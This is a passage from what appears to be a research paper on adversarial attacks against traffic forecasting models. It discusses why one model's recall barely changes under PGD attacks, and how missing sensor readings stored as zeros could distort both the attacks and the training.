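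MinGRE's recall is almost identical with and without the attack, which is suspicious. Its loss function is based on the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts. In Chicago, a model trained with that type of loss but without adversarial training was just as unaffected. The difference between its recall for zeros and for non-zeros stayed at 74.43 points under all four attacks tested. The loss function may therefore provide much of the protection, or it may leave PGD without useful gradients, in which case a different attack could still succeed.

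The zeros in these datasets are real values, so we can only infer what they imply for missing data. Many traffic datasets store missing readings as zeros. If outages are frequent, such a dataset also consists largely of zeros, and a gradient-based attack might mostly perturb sensors that were switched off. Training on that attack could then make the forecaster worse at predicting real traffic. The effect would probably be weaker than for accidents, because missing readings seldom outnumber real ones by as much.

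The problem would be worse if the false zeros were also treated as true future values in training, because the forecaster would then learn to predict an empty road whenever a sensor was likely to fail. Leaving missing values out of the training loss prevents this, and a mask helps with the false zeros in the inputs. Even with both precautions, the attack may select sensors that aren't useful targets, so it would also make sense to exclude sensors with no real readings from the ranking.
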